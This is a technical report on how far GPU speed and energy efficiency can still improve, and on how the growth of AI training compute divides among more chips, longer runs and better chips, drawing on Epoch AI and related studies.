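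After that, designers in the model can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. The H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per core, and the model's median limit is roughly 1.3 million. Designers reach that limit around 2033, and the best GPUs then stay at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

One result suggests that the ceiling is less certain than the dates make it seem. When Epoch AI ran the same projection for the median GPU instead of the best ones, the ceiling came out higher, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, even though the median GPU can't end up faster than the best. This happened because the median GPU had been improving more quickly, and the model extended that trend for longer. Epoch AI trusts the projection for the best GPUs more.

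### What happens when the node names run out

The model's main weakness is that it treats node names as lengths. Epoch AI knew the names were not real dimensions, but used them because they had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor in the past. A reader discussing *Predicting GPU performance* called node size a made-up number and recommended transistor density instead.

TSMC's chips have recently gained much less density than their node names imply. Logic on the 2 nm node is only about 2.6 times as dense as on the 7 nm node. If the nodes had shrunk in line with their names, it would be (7/2)², or about 12 times, as dense. On a scale where the 7 nm node is 7 nm, the 2 nm node is about 4.3 nm.

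Chipmakers also plan nodes with names smaller than the model's floor. TSMC's A14 node, due in 2028, has a name equivalent to 1.4 nm, just under the median floor of 1.5 nm, but imec's roadmap puts the gates at that node 45 nm apart. The roadmap's A5 node, due in 2035 or 2036, would be 0.5 nm by name, below even the hard floor, with gates 42 nm apart. The model's 2030 date is therefore roughly when node names get as small as an atom, which is not a physical limit.

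Correcting the model to use transistor density would make its projected progress slower and its end date much later. On the same scale, 1.5 nm corresponds to about 2 billion transistors per square millimeter. If logic density doubles every seven years, as on imec's roadmap, chips will reach that density around 2047.

### The ceiling and the newest chips

Nvidia's Rubin GPU of 2026 has already reached the bottom of the model's range. NVIDIA lists these peak speeds for one GPU:

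| Arithmetic | Trillion FLOP/s | Multiple of the model's highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 130 | 0.13 |
| TF32 on tensor cores | 2,000 | 2 |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 35 |

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has not broken the ceiling that Epoch AI modeled for 32-bit arithmetic. The model assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size, but Rubin combines two chips with 336 billion transistors in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Each chip does about 65 trillion 32-bit operations per second, slightly fewer than the H100 did four years earlier.

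Nvidia used its additional transistors for tensor cores and short number formats because its customers wanted them, so the lack of progress has nothing to do with the size of atoms. The model leaves out tensor cores, so its ceiling doesn't apply to the arithmetic that AI developers use. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did allow for specialized hardware, forecast in 2020 that the price of computing could fall about a million-fold before leveling off.

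Epoch AI's model also leaves out stacked chips, which Epoch AI lists as a limitation. In the online discussion, one of the researchers expected progress to slow rather than stop, because designers would find ways to compensate. The model is best read as a forecast of when gains from smaller transistors will run out. Even for that purpose, it should be based on transistor density rather than node names.

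### Landauer's limit

A chip that can hold more transistors still has to power them, so other researchers have estimated the least energy an operation can use. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release some heat. Before the erasure, the bit can be either 0 or 1. Afterward it is 0 in both cases, so nobody can work out from the circuit which it was. The circuit has fewer possible states than before, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must make up for this by absorbing heat. The minimum is

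energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, as Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates.

Comparing Landauer's limit with real chips requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes a rough estimate for 8-bit numbers. Multiplication turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten erased bits per operation, one joule could power about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so Landauer's limit leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of about three million.

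No conventional chip could operate close to Landauer's minimum, because heat would make its bits too unreliable to use. Heat jostles the electrons that store a bit, and the chance that it flips a bit held by an energy barrier E is about e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum, the barrier is kT ln 2, so the chance is one half.

Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, and the designer accepts about one error a day. The chance of an error per switch must then be about 10⁻²⁵, which requires a barrier of 58 kT, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is 83 times Landauer's minimum. Error correction would allow a lower barrier but needs extra circuits, which also use energy.

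Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of the energy they use and keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. Engineers have built only small laboratory versions of such circuits. The estimates below are for conventional chips, which turn the energy of nearly every switch into heat.

### How much efficiency conventional chips have left

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the practical limit by adding the energy that transistors and wires use in one 4-bit operation:

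energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers could ever build.

| Quantity | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth might switch, but control circuits add overhead |
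| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one for every switch |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | About five times the distance between gates |
| Capacitance per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | From a tenfold improvement to none |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Today's chips use about 0.7 |

At the midpoint of every range (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The average is lower because in most combinations either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than their midpoint value.

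The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To convert the 4-bit limit to 16 bits, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, since a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. On that assumption, a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

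The table applies the same method to Rubin, using Sharma's figure of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU.

| Format | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated limit | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130–170 |
| 8-bit | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120–155 |
| 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240–310 |

Rubin has more room to improve at 4 bits because its 4-bit arithmetic is only about nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, while the squared rule would allow 16 times.

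The factor of 207 depends heavily on better wires. The capacitance of a wire has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter since at least 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected no improvement over the following 15 years. It also projected that the distance between gates would fall only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, and the voltage only to 0.6 volts. With these three projections and everything else at its midpoint, the limit falls to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, or 11 times the H100's efficiency. About six of that 11 would come from designs that need fewer switches per operation.

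It is especially doubtful that very low voltages would be practical. Because a tenfold change in current takes at least 60 millivolts, a transistor supplied with 0.1 volts can carry at most about 46 times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues cite experiments that found the best efficiency at around 0.2 volts, and other researchers who think working chips need 0.5 volts. Circuits at such voltages are also slow, so a buyer would need many more chips to get the same speed and would save money only if chips were cheap compared with electricity.

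*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), which argues for chips modeled on the brain, gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It puts the minimum energy for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. This can't be the minimum for every number format, because Rubin already uses only 51 to 66 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation. The paper cites Ho and colleagues as a source, but their estimate works out to 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits.

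### The case for more room

The opposing case is that physical limits are too far away to matter soon. Epoch AI summarizes a 2021 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac as arguing that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. Veedrac pointed out that density had kept to its long-term trend through decades of predictions that the trend was about to end. A new warning should therefore come with better reasons than the old ones.

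The factor of 20 in Epoch AI's summary came from the industry's roadmap, which at the time projected that transistors would shrink until about 2028. The transistor dimensions in the roadmap implied a density of about a billion per square millimeter, 20 times the roughly 50 million on Nvidia's 2021 GPUs.

The additional factor of 100 would come from using the third dimension. If a manufacturer stacked 100 of these dense layers, each 40 micrometers thick, the stack would contain about 2 billion atoms for every transistor, because almost all of each layer's thickness is plain silicon. A transistor at the roadmap's density is only about 120 atoms wide. If it were also 120 atoms tall, and wiring and power took up nine times as much space as the transistor itself, it would need only about 20 million atoms, or 100 times fewer.

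This shows that the size of atoms leaves a lot of room for improvement, but not that anyone can make such a device or keep it cool. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a stack of 100 would draw 70 kilowatts in an area about the size of a postage stamp. Shorter wires would save some of that energy. Veedrac thought channels of liquid inside the chip could remove the heat.

The forecast for 2028 has not held up. TSMC's claims imply about 290 million transistors per square millimeter for A14, its densest node planned for that year, less than a third of what the old roadmap implied. Imec's node for 2038 would reach about 756 million, still below the old roadmap's figure for 2028. Even so, AI chips have become much denser. Rubin has about 200 million transistors per square millimeter, four times the 2021 figure, if both of its chips are close to the maximum size a lithography machine can print.

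Veedrac graded the forecasts four years later and reached a similar conclusion. The record seemed compatible with either side, but it fit better with the view that Moore's law was in trouble. Veedrac admitted underestimating how much the stall in on-chip memory would matter and expecting too much from new kinds of memory, most of which little had been heard about since. Stacked logic was still too speculative to judge. The prediction that developers could get much more computing power by spending more had clearly come true.

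### Whether energy already limits chips

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, objected in 2021 that density was the wrong thing to measure because energy already limited GPUs. Without a matching gain in efficiency, more transistors would only add dark silicon, meaning transistors that have to stay switched off to limit power use. Cannell also expected less from better transistors than Veedrac did, because most of the energy goes into moving data along wires.

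Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* models a wire as a row of segments about 1 nm long, each of which loses about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) when a bit passes through at 1 volt. This gives roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter. At that rate, reading one 8-bit number from memory 3 centimeters away would take about 24,000 femtojoules, some 200 times what Rubin uses for an 8-bit operation. A chip therefore has to reuse each number many times to be efficient.

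Critics replied that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, not for moving one. Cannell agreed that light or superconducting wires could do better, but thought neither was practical for the short connections inside a chip. For ordinary wires at 1 volt, Cannell's estimate agrees well with the figure of about 200 femtojoules per millimeter calculated from Ho and colleagues' value for wire capacitance. The estimates differ at low voltage because Cannell assumes that energy falls in proportion to voltage, while Ho and colleagues assume it falls with the square of voltage. At 0.1 volts, Cannell's estimate is 10 femtojoules per millimeter and Ho and colleagues' is 2.

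*Brain Efficiency* estimates that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical energy limit, probably closer to 10, but that transistor density will still rise about 100-fold. Cannell and Veedrac therefore roughly agreed on how many transistors would fit on a chip, but disagreed on whether running them would take too much energy.

Veedrac answered that Nvidia runs its GPUs so fast that the last bit of speed takes a lot of power. The same chip in a laptop, at a lower clock speed and voltage, does far more work per joule. Designers could use extra transistors by running all of them more slowly. Better cooling was also available, and electricity cost much less than the chips.

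Events have supported parts of both arguments. Nvidia raised the power of its top GPU from 700 watts for the H100 to around 2 kilowatts for Rubin, so cooling was not a hard limit. But much of the added speed came from the added power. Sharma notes that Rubin's operations per joule are not uniformly higher than those of Blackwell, the previous generation.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of owning an AI chip. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. This share is low partly because Nvidia's margins are high. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt, so five years of electricity would cost about $4,400, and the chip costs about $6,400 to make. If competition pushed chip prices down toward manufacturing cost, energy efficiency would matter much more to buyers.

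In 2021 Cannell also made a checkable forecast, giving a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028 and a 10 percent chance of about 100 times as many. Cannell later attributed about a factor of two of the tenfold gain to better transistors and a factor of five to better circuits for multiplying short numbers. The table compares Rubin with Nvidia's A100, the top AI chip in 2021, which was rated at 400 watts.

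| Comparison | A100, trillion operations per joule | Rubin, trillion operations per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 0.78 | 1.7–2.2 | 2.2–2.8 |
| 8-bit on both | 1.56 | 7.6–9.7 | 4.9–6.2 |
| 16-bit on the A100, 4-bit on Rubin | 0.78 | 15–19 | 20–25 |

The tenfold gain has already happened for 4-bit operations and is achievable for 8-bit ones. It is unlikely at 16 bits by 2028, though Nvidia could have come closer if it hadn't given more of Rubin's silicon to shorter formats. A 100-fold gain looks unachievable in any format. Cannell's forecast has been more accurate than Veedrac's so far, mainly because Cannell expected most of the gain to come from circuit design rather than transistors.

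### How the estimates compare

| Estimate | What it limits | Room left | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 32-bit speed of one GPU | At most 8 times Rubin's speed | Node names are lengths and can't go far below 1 nm |
| Veedrac | Transistor density | 20 times the density of 2021 GPUs, and 100 times more with tight stacking | The 2021 roadmap holds, and engineers can cool stacked chips |
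| Ho and colleagues | Operations per joule | 207 times the H100's, with a range of 50 to 1,000 | Wires get shorter and work at much lower voltage |
| *Brain Efficiency* | Operations per joule | 10 to 100 times those of 2021 GPUs | Wires hardly improve |
| Katti and colleagues | Operations per joule | None at 4 bits | One floor applies to every number format |
| Forethought | Operations per joule | About 3 million times those of current chips | Only erased bits cost energy |

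These six estimates are not all independent. Forethought's factor of about 200 for today's kind of chip comes from Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues and Cannell, who made the two most careful estimates of energy use, differ mainly in how much they expect wires to improve. With the 2022 roadmap's projections for wires and voltage, Ho and colleagues' formula gives a factor of 11, close to Cannell's view.

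Each recent TSMC node has cut power by about 30 percent at the same speed, and nodes arrive about three years apart, so better transistors alone double efficiency about every six years. At that rate, even the lower estimate, an 11-fold gain, would take about 20 years to reach, and a 207-fold gain would take about 45. Chip designers can shorten these times with more efficient circuits, as they did with tensor cores. Over the next decade, the difficulty and cost of manufacturing will probably slow transistor improvement more than the physical limits in these models will.

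## What the growth of training compute has been made of

Developers have increased the compute behind their largest models four- to fivefold a year, much faster than chips have improved. Better chips supplied about 27 to 37 percent of that growth, depending on the data. Most of the rest came from using more chips and running them for longer. These shares are calculated from past training runs. A run's compute is the product of four factors: the number of chips, peak FLOP/s per chip, utilization and training time. The factors' growth rates multiply too. If a developer uses 1.5 times as many chips each year and runs them 1.4 times as long, compute grows 2.1-fold a year even if the chips never improve. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the logarithm of the growth rate of total compute.

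### How outsiders estimate a training run

Few developers publish all four factors. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, describes two main ways to fill the gaps. One starts from the hardware. OpenAI disclosed that it trained an image generator, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 250 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs for ten days. Epoch AI multiplies this by the V100's peak 16-bit speed and assumes a utilization of 30 percent, which gives

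2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of their chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

The other method counts the arithmetic. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the layers to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, so

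training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. For newer models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should include only the weights in use. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the numbers, because the method doesn't require guessing utilization.

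Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the hardware method. Meta trained it with 16-bit numbers on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, and Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations. At peak speed, the chips could have done about 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so utilization was about 40 percent, well within the usual range.

If a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads the estimate off that curve. This assumes that the developer's methods were about as efficient as everyone else's.

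Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how far off they could be. Its 90 percent intervals extend 3-fold in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10-fold for "likely" ones and 31-fold for "speculative" ones. The GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

Errors this large matter less for growth rates than for estimates of single models. If the compute estimate for one of two training runs five years apart is off by a factor of 3, the yearly growth rate calculated from them is off by a factor of only about 1.25. A trend through many models is more reliable still, unless the errors all go in the same direction.

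### More chips, longer runs and better chips

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. The 90 percent interval for annual growth is four- to sixfold. The trend follows the five largest models at any time. It is less certain for the last year or two because Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025.

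The breakdown into factors covers a slightly different set of models and starts in 2018. Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over that period.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

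The three growth rates multiply to only 3.6, because data on at least one factor is missing for many models. For the models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the direct estimate.

Utilization is missing from the table because only 22 models had an estimate. Among those models, it rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7 percent of the growth in training compute, though the interval for that share includes zero.

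The shares depend somewhat on the choice of models and years. Among only the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth. If the trend starts in 2017 instead of 2018, performance per chip grows 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start includes more of the switch to tensor cores. In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because they used so much compute for simulated games that they distorted the trend.

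Of these factors, the length of training runs has the clearest limit. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for newer chips and methods.

### The largest AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Supercomputers give a second estimate of how much of the growth came from better chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 501 systems from company announcements, rankings and web searches. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit arithmetic when they started operating. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips and the performance of each chip contributed equally, each growing 1.6-fold a year.

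That is faster than the 1.41-fold growth per chip that Epoch AI found for training runs. Owners of the largest systems mostly buy the newest chips, while developers have trained some large models on older ones.

Training compute depends on how long developers run a supercomputer as well as on its speed. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.4-fold a year in the length of the largest training runs. Including this brings the growth of training compute to about 3.6-fold a year, and better chips then account for 37 percent of it. The study's trend in supercomputer performance seems to apply to training runs. The performance of company-owned systems grew 3.0-fold a year, counting each chip's fastest number format, and the performance that the largest runs required grew 3.4-fold, a difference that Pilz and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

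Comparing only the record holders gives a much lower growth rate. In January 2019, the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s. By March 2025, it was Colossus, an xAI machine with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for Summit and 2.0 × 10²⁰ for Colossus, a 57-fold increase. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would have produced an increase of almost 300-fold. The number of chips rose 7.2-fold and the speed of each rose 7.9-fold, so the two again contributed almost equally.

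Summit was far ahead of most systems of its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other machines from 2017 and 2018 well above the later trend, and note that owners used these early machines mainly for science. A study of AI can therefore reasonably leave out the years before 2019, but doing so makes growth look faster than it would in a longer record of large computers.

The study also covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. A few undisclosed systems could change the list of the ten fastest, especially since companies reveal less than governments do.

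Another drawback of splitting growth into more chips and better chips is that it gives an expensive new chip full credit for its speed, although the buyer could have spent the same money on several old chips. The hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. By this measure, higher spending accounts for 70 percent of the growth in performance and better performance per dollar for 30 percent. The costs are rough, and Pilz and colleagues expect nine in ten of their estimates to be within a factor of 3.

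The result is similar for training runs. According to Epoch AI, their cost has risen 3.5-fold a year and their compute fivefold. On those figures, cheaper computing accounts for about 22 percent of the growth in compute, and higher spending, including the cost of longer runs, accounts for the rest.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. The two models came out about five years apart, so compute grew a little over fourfold a year between them. This is slower than the fivefold trend, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020.

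David Patterson and colleagues at Google later estimated that training GPT-3 took about 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's statements about an earlier model and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. It doesn't give separate figures for the number of chips and the training time, so the table combines them.

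| Factor | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours (chips × time) | 3.55 million | 246 million | 69-fold | 58% |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 125 trillion | 990 trillion | 7.9-fold | 28% |
| Utilization | 20% | 57% | 2.9-fold | 14% |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600-fold | 100% |

How the GPU-hours divide between chips and time depends on how much of Colossus xAI used. With all 200,000 chips, the run would have taken 51 days, and the number of chips would account for 41 percent of the growth and longer training for 17 percent. With 100,000 chips, it would have taken 102 days, and the number of chips would account for 31 percent and longer training for 26 percent. The share from better chips is the same in both cases, and is close to the 27 percent in Epoch AI's wider breakdown.

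Smaller transistors account for only part of the gain per chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, 3.8 times as many as the V100, on a chip of almost the same size. If a chip's computing speed rises in proportion to its number of transistors, greater density accounts for about 18 percent of the growth in compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4, measured on a logarithmic scale. If density had stayed at the V100's level and everything else had been the same, Grok 4's compute would have been about 420 times GPT-3's instead of 1,600 times.

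### How shorter numbers enter the count

Utilization of 57 percent would be unusually high for a run as large as Grok 4's. The figure could be that high because xAI used 8-bit numbers for part of the training, or because the estimate of GPU-hours or of total operations is wrong. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so if the whole run had used 8-bit numbers, utilization would have been about 29 percent. The share of growth from better chips would then rise from 28 to 37 percent, and the share from utilization would fall from 14 to 5.

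This ambiguity arises because Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whether it uses 32 bits or 8. Outsiders who know that a developer has switched to shorter numbers record a higher peak speed, while those who don't may record an implausibly high utilization or underestimate the run. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used tensor cores, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

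Developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019 and then moved to 16 bits. Some have since moved to 8. In the supercomputer data, the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year at a fixed 16 bits, and 3.0-fold when counting each chip's fastest format from 32 to 8 bits. This suggests that shorter formats added roughly 11 percent a year, or about a tenth of the total growth.

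Counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally makes sense for a developer whose model trains as well with either. But it combines the gain from halving precision, which can be repeated only a few more times, with gains from denser transistors and better circuits.

### The supply of new chips

Total chip sales have grown more slowly than the largest training runs. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100 reached the market. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2023 and 550,000 a year later.

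Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Epoch AI measures supply in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number sold. Its estimates are best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing products, and weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has little direct evidence. Even for Nvidia, the estimate of 550,000 chips sold in early 2024 has a range of 467,000 to 647,000 from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

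The total stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to a January 2026 estimate, partly because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to that rate.

Higher spending and better chips together explain the growth in supply fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, so the two together would increase supply about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). This matches the actual growth partly by luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and for equipment unrelated to AI. On these figures, performance per dollar accounts for 43 percent of the growth in supply, a larger share than for training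 runs, because total spending has grown more slowly than spending on the largest models. With the longer-run gain of about 30 percent a year in performance per dollar, supply would grow 2.2-fold a year and the share would be 33 percent.

Leading developers have outgrown the market by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which means OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year. Over the two years, compute rose 17-fold and power capacity 9.5-fold, so more efficient chips account for only a 1.8-fold increase. At the end of 2025, OpenAI still used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute.

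The largest sites have also grown faster than supply. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, Colossus 2, now has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

### Compute outside the final run

The four-factor product covers only the training run that produces a released model. Developers use much more compute for experiments, generating training data and models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to final training runs.

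The size of the final training run can therefore be a poor guide to a developer's total compute. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the company's computing capacity was growing rapidly. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods for post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods let them get the same performance with about a tenth as much pre-training compute. Record training runs could therefore pause because developers have found a better use for their chips, even if chip progress hasn't slowed.

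### How better chips affect spending

Dividing growth into shares treats the factors as independent, but a developer's budget depends partly on what chips can do. Suppose chips give twice as much performance per dollar, and developers respond by spending 1.5 times as much, so compute triples. Without the better chips, spending would not have risen, and compute would not have grown at all. Dividing out the chips' factor of 2 would still leave compute growing by a factor of 1.5, which understates the effect of chip progress in this case.

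Something like this probably happened with GPT-3. To train it in the same time at the same utilization, OpenAI would have needed about 66,000 of Nvidia's earlier P100s instead of 10,000 V100s, and might well have trained a smaller model. Pilz and colleagues argue that GPT-3 and the products that followed it led companies to invest much more in AI, which paid for the larger systems of later years. Some of the growth in the number of chips therefore depended on earlier chips having been good enough to make GPT-3 practical.

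Other evidence suggests that spending can rise for reasons besides better chips. Performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, yet the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Governments and universities could buy much the same chips as companies, but the performance of their leading systems grew only 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies. If performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year for both groups, the number of chips in leading systems grew about 70 percent a year for companies and about 20 percent for governments and universities. Companies expected to make money from AI, and that mattered as much as the quality of the chips.

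Slower chip progress could lead some developers to spend more. A company that has to match a competitor's model needs a certain amount of compute, and if new chips are no better than old ones, it has to buy more of them. Removing chip progress from the product would then overstate the loss of compute, at least while the company could get enough money, chips and power.

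## Whether more chips can replace faster chips

If chips stopped getting faster, developers could still train larger models by using more chips, as long as the chips didn't spend most of their time waiting for data. Engineering models of training suggest that this can work for runs roughly 20 to 200 times as large as the largest so far, depending on how the chips are linked. Beyond that, each added chip contributes less, and eventually adding chips stops helping.

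### The argument that memory would stop growth

In 2023 Constantin argued that buying more chips would not help much, because they would spend more and more time waiting for data from memory. Memory bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, while peak FLOP/s had grown 90,000-fold. The best training runs reached about 60 percent of peak speed, and Constantin attributed the shortfall to waiting for memory, which took up about 2.5 months of a six-month run. She calculated that training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 without more than doubling that wait. The trend at the time pointed to 631-fold growth by 2030.

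Her two limits almost exactly match how much memory bandwidth would grow at its old rate, 3.3-fold in seven years and 18-fold in 17. The calculation therefore assumes that a training run's total bandwidth grows only as fast as a single chip's, and that every operation needs a fixed amount of data from memory. Neither assumption holds. Each GPU has its own memory, so ten times as many GPUs have ten times the bandwidth, and large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it.

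Training compute passed the 3-fold limit long ago. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. The highest estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 (Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's data). That is about 47 times as much in three and a half years.

Constantin's caveats have held up better than her headline figure. She noted that better software might loosen the memory limit by a factor of ten or more, which could let compute grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030.

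### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² results needs n multiplications and n additions. With 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, or 6n² bytes in total. The intensity is therefore

2n³ / 6n² = n/3 operations per byte

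An Nvidia Blackwell GPU can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and has a memory bandwidth of roughly 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it must do about 310 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to run at full speed. Multiplying two square matrices exceeds that ratio when they are larger than about 940 by 940. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 numbers wide, and multiplying square matrices of that size allows about 4,100 operations per byte, 13 times what the chip needs.

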